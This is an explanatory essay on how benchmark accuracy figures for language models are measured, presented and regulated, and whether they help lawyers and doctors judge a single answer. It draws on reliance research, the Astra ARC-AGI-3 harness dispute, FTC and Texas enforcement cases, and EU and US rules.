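# Stating a language model's benchmark accuracy to professional users: does the figure help or distort their expectations of a single answer?

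## What an accuracy figure measures and what a user needs to know

Lawyers use language models, which are computer programs that generate text in response to text, to review contracts, and doctors and engineers use them in their own work. Developers usually describe how good a model is by its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Users often see a single percentage, the share of tasks the model got right. People disagree about whether professionals should hear this figure, because it is real evidence about the model but a poor guide to any one answer.

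Suppose a lawyer uses a contract-review assistant built on a language model, and the vendor has told her that it scored 90% on a benchmark. She asks it whether a clause in a supply agreement lets her client transfer the contract to another company without the supplier's consent, and the assistant answers yes. She now has to decide whether to accept that answer.

### Where the 90% comes from

To make such a benchmark, someone collects contract clauses, writes a question about each, and has experienced lawyers settle the answer key. The assistant then answers every question, and a scoring rule marks each answer. For yes-or-no questions, the rule can simply give 1 for an answer that matches the key and 0 otherwise. Free-text answers are harder to score, because one that gets the clause right but misses an exception could be marked right or wrong. If the assistant matches the key on 450 of 500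 questions, its accuracy is 90%.

Another 500 questions of the same kind would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to estimate the size of that difference by treating the questions as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool and estimating the model's average over the whole pool. With right-or-wrong scoring, the standard error (roughly, how far the score typically lands from the pool average) is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions. For a score of 90% on 500 questions, that is √(0.9 × 0.1/500), or about 1.3 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, from roughly 87% to 93%.

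Smaller tests give wider intervals. With 100 questions the interval runs from 84% to 96%, and with 20 the formula gives 77% to 103%, which is impossible because accuracy can't exceed 100%. The paper *Position* (2025) advises against using this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and one of its examples is a real tool-use benchmark with 20. Related questions also make a test less precise. The reading-comprehension benchmark DROP asks several questions about each passage, and when Miller allowed for this, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. If the lawyer's 500 questions came from 50 contracts, and the assistant tended to get all of a contract's questions right or all of them wrong, the test's precision would be closer to that of a 50-question test than a 500-question one, and the interval would widen to roughly 82% to 98%.

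Users who hear only "90%" are unlikely to make this allowance. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) report asking undergraduates which of two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and one with about 15, would record more days on which over 60% of the babies were boys. The smaller one would, because small samples stray further from the average, but only 21 of the 95 students chose it and 53 thought the two would be about the same.

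The interval accounts for chance in the choice of test items. If the assistant answered each question only once, the interval also accounts for chance in its answers, because a model can answer the same question differently on a second try. The interval does not account for any other source of error, such as mistakes in the answer key or the possibility that the benchmark contains only American contracts while the lawyer works with English ones.

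### Two inferences

To get from the 90% to her clause, the lawyer has to make two separate inferences, and either can fail while the other holds.

She first has to infer from the test questions to her own work. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats part of this step statistically. It separates benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across a broader population of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, and NIST notes that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. But no formula can establish that this lawyer's supply agreements belong to the population from which the benchmark's clauses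 came. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, explain that a model's stated accuracy (the accuracy a user is told it has) may not match its accuracy in use because the data behind the figure may look very different from the cases that users bring.

Suppose the first inference succeeds completely, and the assistant is right on 90% of the questions this lawyer will ever ask it. She still has to get from that average to the clause in front of her. Miller's notation makes the gap easy to see. He writes the score on question i as

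sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ

where xᵢ is the mean score the model would get on that question over many attempts and εᵢ is the luck of a single attempt. A benchmark estimates the average of x over all the questions. The lawyer needs x for one question, hers, which is the case-level reliability of the assistant on this clause. An average of 90% fits an assistant with x = 0.9 on every clause, and it fits equally well an assistant that always gets nine clauses in ten right and always gets the tenth wrong.

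### Trust and reliance

Research on how people use such systems distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, which experimenters usually measure by questionnaire. The lawyer might, for example, rate her trust in the assistant from one to ten. Reliance is behaviour, such as putting the assistant's reading into her advice to the client. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, insist on the distinction because high trust ratings do not show that people rely on a system when they should. A lawyer may also rely on an assistant she distrusts because the client wants the memo by morning. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, list saving time and reducing workload among the reasons besides trust that people rely on a system.

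Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. If the clause does allow a transfer without consent, the lawyer relies on the assistant appropriately by accepting its "yes" and under-relies by rejecting it. If a later amendment withdrew the permission and the assistant missed it, accepting the "yes" is over-reliance and overriding it is appropriate. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a real case of over-reliance in which lawyers filed a court brief citing six nonexistent cases generated by a language model.

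These definitions depend on who turns out to be right, which the lawyer does not know when she decides. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, give a version closer to something she could act on, in which people rely on the system where it is more accurate than they are. They add that people find this comparison hard because they misjudge both their own accuracy on difficult tasks and the system's accuracy in individual cases. So even if the lawyer knew x exactly for this clause, she would also need to know her own chance of reading it correctly.

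### Measuring reliance: ten clauses

In experiments, participants typically give an initial answer, see the system's answer, and then have a chance to change their own. Yin and colleagues used this procedure with laypeople predicting the outcomes of speed dates, and computed two measures. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the system's answer. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the participant changed to the system's answer.

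Suppose two lawyers, A and B, read the same ten clauses, each of which raises a yes-or-no question. Their first readings are identical and are right on seven of the clauses, while the assistant is right on nine.

| Clauses | First reading (both lawyers) | Assistant | Lawyer A's final reading | Lawyer B's final reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | right | right | right | right |
| 7–8 | wrong | right | switches, right | switches, right |
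| 9 | wrong | right | switches, right | keeps her own, wrong |
| 10 | right | wrong | keeps her own, right | switches, wrong |

Both lawyers end up agreeing with the assistant on nine of the ten clauses, an agreement fraction of 90%. Both first disagreed with it on four clauses and switched to its answer on three of them, a switch fraction of 75%. But A gets all ten clauses right and B gets only eight, because B rejects the assistant's correct answer on clause 9 (under-reliance) and accepts its wrong answer on clause 10 (over-reliance).

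In six of the nine agreements, the lawyers had already reached the assistant's answer on their own. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) therefore treats switching as a stricter measure than agreement. Neither fraction distinguishes A from B, because doing so requires knowing which answers were correct. Raees and Papangelis describe a newer pair of measures that use this information. The first counts how often a person who was initially wrong switched to the system's correct answer. A did so in three out of three cases and B in two out of three. The second counts how often a person who was initially right kept their answer when the system was wrong. A did so in the one such case, and B did not.

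Studies also count over-reliance differently. If a lawyer and the assistant both misread a clause and she keeps her answer, the older convention counts this as over-reliance, although the advice changed nothing. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, counts only cases where people were right until the AI misled them. It found that this happened on 1.7% of the occasions when people were initially correct. That rate is not comparable with over-reliance rates from studies that use the older convention. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay participants or crowd workers, so there is little direct evidence about practising professionals.

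The ten clauses also show how well a lawyer can do knowing only average accuracy. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) takes as its baseline the larger of two total payoffs, one from always following the human and the other from always following the AI. If all errors are equally serious, always following the lawyer's first reading gives seven correct clauses and always following the assistant gives nine. A lawyer who knew only those two averages should therefore accept every answer from the assistant. B used her own judgement and did worse than that. A did better, but she needed some way to distinguish clause 10 from clauses 7 to 9, which neither average could provide.

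### Anchoring

The usual worry about giving people a number like 90% is that it will act as an anchor, a number seen early that pulls later judgements towards it. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated this effect by spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The group given 10 had a median estimate of 25, and the group given 65 had a median of 45. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Their explanation is that people start from the number they have and adjust away from it, but typically stop too soon.

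Tversky and Kahneman also describe a study by Bar-Hillel in which people could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row, putting the marble back each time, from a bag that was 90% red. Most preferred the seven draws, although that bet had a 48% chance of success and the single draw had a 50% chance. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people started from the 90% and did not lower their estimate enough. The lawyer faces similar odds. If a contract-review assistant has a 90% chance of being right on each of seven clauses, and its errors are independent, it also has a 48% chance of getting all seven right.

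The number on the wheel had no bearing on African countries, so any influence it had was a mistake. A benchmark score, however, does bear on whether the assistant is right, and a lawyer who ignored it completely would be discarding evidence. People do sometimes ignore this kind of evidence. Tversky and Kahneman told participants that a man came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, or from a group with the proportions reversed. With no further information, participants used the proportions correctly. When they also read a short character sketch that was useless for guessing his profession, they put the chance that he was an engineer at 50% in both conditions. A stated accuracy is also a background rate, and a fluent answer might lead users to neglect it in the same way, though the experiment did not test this.

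The weight the lawyer should give the 90% figure depends on the first of her two inferences. Suppose she checks 20 of the assistant's readings on her own contracts and finds 16 correct, or 80%. If her contracts are just like those in the benchmark, she should pool the results, which gives 466 right out of 520, or 89.6%. Her result is not alarming in that case, because an assistant that is right 90% of the time will make four or more errors in 20 about 13% of the time. If her contracts are of a different kind, the 500 test questions are weak evidence about them, and she should move her estimate most of the way to 80%. Staying near 90% would then be anchoring. An experimenter who observes only that a stated figure moved people's decisions cannot tell whether they anchored on it or gave it the weight it deserved.

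## How accuracy figures are presented to professional users

To decide how much weight to give the 90% figure, the lawyer needs to know which contracts the benchmark contained and how the model was tested. Whether she can find this out depends largely on where she sees the figure.

### Where professionals see the figures

Many accuracy figures first appear when a developer launches a model. The announcement includes tables comparing the model's benchmark scores with its rivals' scores, and the developer usually also publishes a longer technical document called a system card or model card. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the ARC-AGI series of puzzle benchmarks, notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC-AGI scores in their model cards in 2025.

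A lawyer or doctor who uses the model inside another company's product may never see these documents. That company may publish a figure from its own test on its website, repeat someone else's figure, or offer only praise from customers. Independent leaderboards rank models from different developers on the same tests, sometimes by combining several benchmarks into one index. Hospitals and large firms may also ask for accuracy figures when they buy software, but the staff who use it may not see the paperwork.

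Inside a product, users often see marks on individual outputs but no overall accuracy percentage. *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025), a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission, describes one example. Workado's website advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, while the tool itself coloured each sentence red, orange or green according to how likely it was to be AI-written. Users could not tell from the percentage or the colours how often a red sentence really was AI-written.

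### Two scores for one model

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra. The same day ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with no instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on one run and 99.9% on another.

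The difference came from the harness, the software that passes a task to the model and controls which tools the model can use and what information it keeps from one step to the next. Memory matters in these games because each one takes many moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every developer's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and, in long games, replaces older material with a summary, a step called compaction.

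OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains that the score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline. Neither percentage is therefore the share of games that Astra got right, and a reader would be wrong to take 62.7% to mean that it fails 37 games in 100. ARC Prize sets the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the people who completed it. People can solve every game in the benchmark, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

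OpenAI publicised the higher figure, 99.9%, in the opening paragraph of its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The harness appears only in a footnote, which says that two changed settings "better match real-world performance". The results table compares the 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, as the technology news site TNW pointed out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly the ability to learn anything a person can.) The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. TNW admits that its own launch coverage repeated the mismatched pair. In OpenAI's July tests on the benchmark's public games, Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, so OpenAI already knew how much the harness could matter for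 Sol.

OpenAI also reports the best score from any reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. ARC Prize published the scores for all six effort settings. With the Standard harness, Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With the Provider Adapter, they ranged from 96.7% with reasoning switched off to 99.9% at high effort, and maximum effort gave 98.6%. Picking the best of several results can inflate a score even when the settings make no real difference. If a model is right 90% of the time and six testers each give it a different set of 500 questions, the best of the six scores will average about 91.7%. The effect is smaller when the questions stay the same, because the scores then differ only through randomness in the model's answers.

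Both harnesses are defensible. OpenAI argues that its models use retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, so a test without them understates what customers get. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare developers on equal terms, and also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness. It now publishes both results with labels.

The harness that matters to the lawyer, though, is the one in her contract-review product. OpenAI advises software companies to use its newer programming interface, retain the model's reasoning and turn on compaction. A vendor that uses the older interface may be selling a product built on Astra that discards most of its earlier reasoning about a long contract. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that rival developers cannot use the Provider Adapter, whereas TNW says the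 adapter relies on documented features that any developer can call. OpenAI's advice supports TNW, at least for companies that build on OpenAI's models. But a particular vendor may not have turned those features on.

### What else the launch table left out

The launch announcement has 40 rows of scores, none with a margin of error or the number of test items. According to a note beneath the tables, OpenAI ran the tests in its research environment or through its API, and ChatGPT's output may differ slightly because it has different instructions and tools.

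The tables are more useful to some professions than to others. For doctors, they show that Astra scored 63.4% on HealthBench Professional, against 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A doctor can't read this as 63 correct answers in 100, because OpenAI adjusts the score for the length of the answers and, according to a footnote on the rival models, another language model, GPT-5.4, did the grading. Instead of a legal benchmark score, lawyers get a quotation from the head of applied research at Harvey, which sells legal AI, calling Astra "a significant quality improvement over GPT‑5.6 Sol across complex legal tasks".

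Security engineers get two figures for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The second figure counts a task as solved if any of the four attempts succeeded, so it is only useful to an engineer who can tell which attempt that was. Sol's figures were 55.9% and 68.7%. If Sol had had a 55.9% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would have solved about 96% of them within four attempts (1 − (1 − 0.559)⁴). It must have failed repeatedly on many of the same tasks, which an engineer could not have learned from the single-attempt figure alone.

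The table also has a row for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. On OpenAI's internal benchmark, Astra's rate is 4.2% and Sol's is 12.2%. This benchmark seems to measure how often a model misrepresents its own capabilities, because the announcement describes an evaluation in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to do so, and the two rates differ by about that factor. A lawyer worried about invented cases could misread Astra's rate as meaning that about one answer in 25 contains a fabrication. TNW reports that on a knowledge benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92%. The 4.2% and 51% rates may both be correct, because the tests differ, but a buyer could not tell from the word "hallucination" alone which kind of mistake each test counted.

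Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers cited by TNW, looked in the system card for the method behind the internal hallucination benchmark and found "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. The number matters because a rate of 4.2% has a 95% interval of roughly 2.4% to 6.0% on 500 items, but roughly 3.6% to 4.8% on 5,000.

The table below compares two of OpenAI's figures with ARC Prize's lower score. All three appeared on launch day without a test date.

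| | HealthBench Professional, 63.4% | Internal hallucination benchmark, 4.2% | ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | OpenAI | OpenAI | ARC Prize |
| Task set | named, but no number of questions | no description in the table, no number of items | named, but no number of games |
| Sampling error | none | none | none |
| Attempts | best result at any reasoning effort | best result at any reasoning effort | results at six effort levels, but no number of runs |
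| Tools and memory | a general note that ChatGPT may differ | a general note that ChatGPT may differ | a description of each harness |
| Kinds of error | no breakdown | no breakdown | no breakdown |

Forlini (2026) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that OpenAI had also altered several scores after first publishing the announcement. According to TNW's account of her findings, Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% by 5.20 that afternoon, and later back to 4.2%. A rival model's score on a mathematics benchmark fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. A vendor that copied Astra's 2% figure into a brochure would have advertised less than half the original hallucination rate.

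Reuel and Hardy suspect "benchmaxxing", their word for rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have a few percentage points of noise, depending on the model version, the software around it and the run. Some of OpenAI's revisions favoured rivals, including two that raised Anthropic's scores on HealthBench Professional. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, an AI data company, said that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch, and proposed that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published figure. The revisions alone don't establish whether OpenAI was correcting mistakes or choosing favourable runs. But if the noise is a few points, the tables should show it, because many of the gaps between models are no larger.

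### Workado and the 98% detector

Regulators have acted against two companies over accuracy figures. The FTC brought a case against one of them, Workado, for advertising a real test result as if it applied to a different kind of text from the one tested.

Workado sold its AI-text detector mainly to marketers, advertisers, students and other writers, who could pay $49 a month for unlimited use from September 2023 to August 2024. The company advertised that the tool could tell with 98.3% accuracy whether text was human or AI-generated. It also said that the tool could detect text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and that its training material included blog posts and Wikipedia. According to the FTC's complaint, Workado had not built the underlying model. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis, trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT,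 and published it online.

The students had tested the model on academic text, non-academic text and a mixture of the two, and published the results. The 98.3% came from academic text. On non-academic text, which included both human and AI writing, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written text. The FTC alleges that Workado relied on the academic result alone and never tested the tool on the marketing copy and other plain writing that its customers submitted.

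The 74.5% and 53.2% figures are easy to confuse, and the FTC itself blurred the difference in its April 2025 press release by calling 53% the "accuracy rate on general-purpose content". In the complaint, 53.2% is the share of AI-written text that the model detected, which doesn't measure how it did on human writing. If the test had equal amounts of human and AI-written text, and both figures came from the same run, the model must have recognised about 96% of the human text. It would then have been right about 93% of the time when it called a text AI-written, but only about 67% of the time when it called a text human. Workado promoted the tool to marketers who wanted to know whether their AI-written copy would pass as human, so they were relying on the less accurate "human" verdict.

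The FTC gave final approval to a settlement with Workado in August 2025. According to the FTC's announcement, the order bars Workado from making claims about how well its AI-detection products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. Workado must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and send the agency a compliance report after one year and in each of the following three. Under a further provision described in the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), Workado would have to post a description of the supporting evidence on a product's web pages within a day of making a claim about that product. If that rule had applied in 2023, a customer could have learned from the website that the 98.3% came from research abstracts.

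The order covers only Workado's products that detect AI-generated or AI-altered content, and it settles allegations that no court has tested. But the complaint is based on the general US ban on deceptive business practices, so the FTC could use the same argument against a company that used a test on the wrong kind of contracts to sell a contract-review assistant.

### Pieces and the hallucination rate

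In the second case, Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells AI tools for clinical documentation, had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement after an investigation found that the company's accuracy metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%. The two figures are the same, since 0.001% is 1 in 100,000, but a buyer who saw both might not notice.

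A rate that low is very hard to establish. Even if a tester finds no severe hallucinations in a sample of the tool's outputs, the sample must contain about 300,000 outputs to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000, because a tool with exactly that rate would still have about a 5% chance of producing 300,000 outputs without a severe hallucination. Someone would also have to check every output against the patient's record and decide which errors count as severe. The Attorney General quotes the advertised rate without specifying whether the 100,000 are notes, sentences or separate facts. A long note contains many facts, so the same tool could have a tiny error rate per fact and a much higher one per note.

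Pieces agreed to disclose correctly how accurate its products are, and to ensure that hospital staff who use them to treat patients understand how far to rely on the products. The second requirement goes further than the Workado order, which covers the evidence behind a claim but leaves users to work out what the claim means for a decision. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate. It described the agreement as an assurance of voluntary compliance, not a financial settlement. The public therefore has the Attorney General's finding and the company's denial, but no independently established error rate to replace the advertised one.

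### Legal duties to declare accuracy

In both cases, the company chose to make the claim. The European Union's AI Act requires some companies to state a figure. Under Article 15, the instructions for use of a high-risk AI system must declare its levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics. Article 13 requires the level of accuracy against which the provider tested and validated the system, and which users can expect, along with any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. A rule like this would have required Workado to tell customers that its detector was less accurate on non-academic text.

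The Act does not prescribe a particular metric in either article, nor does it require a margin of error or the number of test items. Article 13 requires information about performance for specific persons or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used, but only "when appropriate". It also requires, where applicable, information that helps users interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. It does not require a probability that a given output is correct, so a provider could meet this requirement with general guidance.

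Much professional software also falls outside these duties. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps courts research and interpret facts and law, but it would not normally cover a private lawyer's contract-review assistant. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, also postponed the duties, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act itself lists, such as those in courts and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, a group that included medical devices when the EU adopted the Act in 2024.

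US law has no equivalent general duty. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, it lets clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software when treating an individual patient. This condition concerns the single case but does not mention accuracy, so a vendor could meet it without publishing any accuracy figure.

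HTI-1, a rule the US Department of Health and Human Services published in January 2024, comes closer to the European approach. It applies to electronic health record software that the department certifies. Developers that supply predictive tools with this software must let users see information about each tool, including how valid its predictions were on test data from the same source as the training data and, where the information exists, on data from elsewhere. The rule also covers measures of fairness, which compare the tool's performance across groups of patients. A hospital doctor with this information would know more about where an accuracy figure came from than most readers of a launch table, but she still would not have a probability for the patient in front of her. In December 2025 the department proposed removing these requirements, so a hospital should check whether they still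 apply before counting on receiving the information.

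## Three views on whether to state the figure

These laws specify which documents must contain an accuracy figure, but not whether hearing it helps a lawyer or doctor. Some researchers would tell users the figure and how the developer measured it. Others think the figure can help people choose between models but doesn't establish that a model's output is reliable. A third group would give users information about the particular answer in front of them and give the average less prominence. Most of these researchers wrote about machine learning in general, so applying their views to a lawyer using a contract-review assistant extends them slightly.

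### State the figure

People form expectations about a system even when nobody gives them a figure. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), a lie-detection experiment, participants could switch from their own guess to an AI advisor's. Those who didn't know the advisor's accuracy still formed an estimate of it, and the higher the estimate, the more likely they were to switch. On average, they overestimated the low- and medium-quality advisors and were about right on the high-quality one. When the experimenters revealed the true accuracy, people relied less on the two weaker advisors and about as much as before on the best. Lawyers might start out more sceptical than these participants, so hearing that a model is 90% accurate could make them rely on it more.

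If users are going to have an expectation anyway, a measurement seems a better basis for it than a slogan. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of how the public read reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. People took "very likely" to mean about 60%, although the panel's guidelines define it as more than 90%. A vendor's "highly accurate" has no official definition at all. People can misunderstand numbers too. In a survey of Americans and Germans that the same review cites, 20% could not say which of 1%, 5% and 10% was the biggest risk of getting a disease. Lawyers and doctors would presumably do better, but the review's advice to give words and numbers together seems sensible for them as well.

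A number also makes it easier to hold a vendor to account. The FTC could compare Workado's advertised 98.3% with the model's published test results. Workado's claim would have been much harder to check if it had only called its detector "a significant quality improvement".

The best-known proposal for publishing such figures routinely is the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) complain that people have no way to learn about a trained model's systematic errors before they deploy it. One of their examples is commercial face recognition software that failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Mitchell and colleagues want every released model to come with a document of one or two pages, like the datasheets for electronic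 components, that describes its intended and unsuitable uses, the test data and the reasons for choosing each metric. The document would also break the results down by relevant groups and conditions, with confidence intervals where possible.

A bare "90%" would fall well short of this. A model card for the contract-review assistant might give separate results for supply agreements, leases and employment contracts. It would also report each kind of error separately because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, the relative importance of errors depends on the use. Their sample card for a smile detector shows that the detector was wrong much more often when it classified an older man as smiling than when it classified other people as smiling. A lawyer would want to know whether the assistant's "yes, the client can transfer the contract" was wrong more often than its "no".

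Kamada, Wang and Yuizono (2026), who ran experiments on stated accuracy, also recommend telling users the figure if it is reliable and well calibrated. That condition would rule out much current practice, including Workado's claim of 98.3% accuracy.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a model card's usefulness depends on the integrity of the people who write it. They doubt that anyone can soon standardise the cards enough to prevent misleading results, and suggest outside audits as another safeguard. *EvalCards* (2025) adds that the original guidance predates general-purpose models. A smile detector does one thing, and its developer can list the main groups of people it will be used on. But the language model behind a contract-review assistant may also write code and summarise medical notes, and no two-page card could report its accuracy separately for every kind of work users give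 it.

### Use it to choose a model, not to vouch for answers

Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, argues that defenders and critics of benchmarks are usually talking about different uses of the same number. A developer checking whether a new version of a model is better than the old one needs only a direction, which Koyejo calls a compass. A regulator deciding whether a system is safe to allow needs the score itself to be meaningful, which Koyejo calls a certificate. Since the 1960s, program evaluators have made the same distinction between formative evaluation, which helps people improve something while they are making it, and summative evaluation, which judges whether the finished thing works.

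Koyejo's main evidence comes from image recognition. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a fresh test set for ImageNet, a benchmark that researchers had used for years, and ran existing models on it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models barely changed. Suppose the lawyer's firm is choosing between two assistants that score 90% and 84%, and both do 12 points worse on the firm's own contracts. The firm would still be right to buy the higher-scoring one. But a lawyer who relied on the 90% figure would expect 10 wrong readings in every 100 and get 22.

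OpenAI's mismatched comparison of Astra and Sol on ARC-AGI-3 similarly exaggerated Astra's lead but still ranked the better model first.

Koyejo worries about what the essay calls migration, in which someone takes a number produced for one purpose and uses it for another without checking that it is valid there. A developer who misreads a benchmark during development may waste a training run, but if a system that isn't ready passes a threshold and reaches users, the people harmed usually had no part in the measurement. With the contract-review assistant, that could be the lawyer's client. Unlike a regulator, however, a firm can try the product on old contracts before relying on it.

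Koyejo's certificate would apply to a whole system, so even a perfect one would justify only the first of the lawyer's two inferences, from the test to her own work. She would still have to infer from the system's accuracy on her work how far to trust its answer about this clause. A score can be good enough for choosing a model without supporting either inference.

Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues make a broader case against trusting the level in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024. They object to the "disproportionate trust" that people place in benchmarks, and conclude that benchmarks can't currently be the only or even the main source of the assurances about safety and capability that policymakers want. In one of their examples, a model that seemed good at finding collapsed lungs in X-rays had learned to spot chest drains, which doctors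 insert to treat the condition and which appeared in most of the positive training images. When researchers removed the images with drains, performance fell by over 20%. The original score would have misled a doctor about patients who don't yet have a drain, who are the ones she would want help with.

The review also quotes Narayanan and Kapoor on models that pass professional exams: "it's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day". It also reports the complaint that most benchmarks count successes and provide little information about how a model fails. Because Eriksson and colleagues selected publications that mainly criticise benchmarks, their review is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

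Some of these criticisms also cast doubt on using scores to choose models. Eriksson and colleagues cite researchers at Google who describe a "benchmark lottery", in which a method can look better for reasons that have little to do with its quality. Koyejo accepts that rankings can fail, for instance when developers train their models for a test to different degrees, and cites a 2026 study which found that close to half of widely used benchmarks no longer separate the best models. I read Koyejo as claiming that a ranking needs less evidence behind it than a certificate does but still needs some, so buyers can't trust just any leaderboard.

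### Start with the answer in front of the user

The third view focuses on the single clause the lawyer is deciding about. Bhatt and colleagues argue that people who treat all of a model's predictions alike will rely too much on the doubtful ones and too little on the good ones, so they want systems to show how uncertain each prediction is. Their running example is a tool that helps doctors diagnose breast cancer. They suggest that a doctor could use it better if she saw how uncertain its prediction for a patient was before acting on it.

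Their argument uses decision theory, in which the best action is the one with the lowest expected loss. Suppose the loss from acting on a wrong reading is 20 times the loss from checking a clause, and a check always finds the right answer. If the assistant's chance of being right on a clause is x, accepting its answer has an expected loss of 20 × (1 − x), and checking has a loss of 1. The lawyer should therefore check whenever the chance of error is above 5%.

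Suppose checking a clause costs a lawyer 1 unit and missing an error costs her 20. If she knows only that the assistant is right 90% of the time, every clause has a 10% chance of error as far as she can tell, so she should check them all. Checking 100 clauses costs 100, while accepting them all has an expected cost of 200. Now suppose the assistant also gives accurate confidence scores, 98% for 80 of the clauses and 58% for the other 20. Its average accuracy is still 90%, but the lawyer can accept the 80 and check only the 20. Her expected cost is then 52 (20 for the checks and 32 for the 1.6 errors she can expect to miss).

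All of that saving depends on the scores being right. If they are meaningless, and the assistant is right 90% of the time in both groups, the same policy costs 180, and she would have done better to ignore the scores and check everything. Bhatt and colleagues therefore make calibration a precondition for using uncertainty this way. They also point out that calibration isn't enough, because an assistant that attached "90%" to every answer, and was right 90% of the time, would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the lawyer decide which clauses to check. A headline accuracy figure has much the same limitation, even when it carries over perfectly to her work.

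A system can also act on its uncertainty by declining to answer, which Bhatt and colleagues call a reject option. The assistant might pass back to the lawyer any clause it estimates it has more than a 5% chance of misreading. An underconfident assistant will send her clauses it had read correctly, and an overconfident one will keep clauses it should have sent.

Users can also learn which kinds of case a system often gets wrong. *Rigor in AI* (2025) warns that aggregate metrics can hide where systems tend to fail or succeed, and recommends reporting results in more detail. If the lawyer were warned that the assistant often misses later amendments, she would know to look for them, even if the assistant could not estimate its own chance of error. Mitchell and colleagues ask for the same kind of breakdown, so the first and third views overlap on this point.

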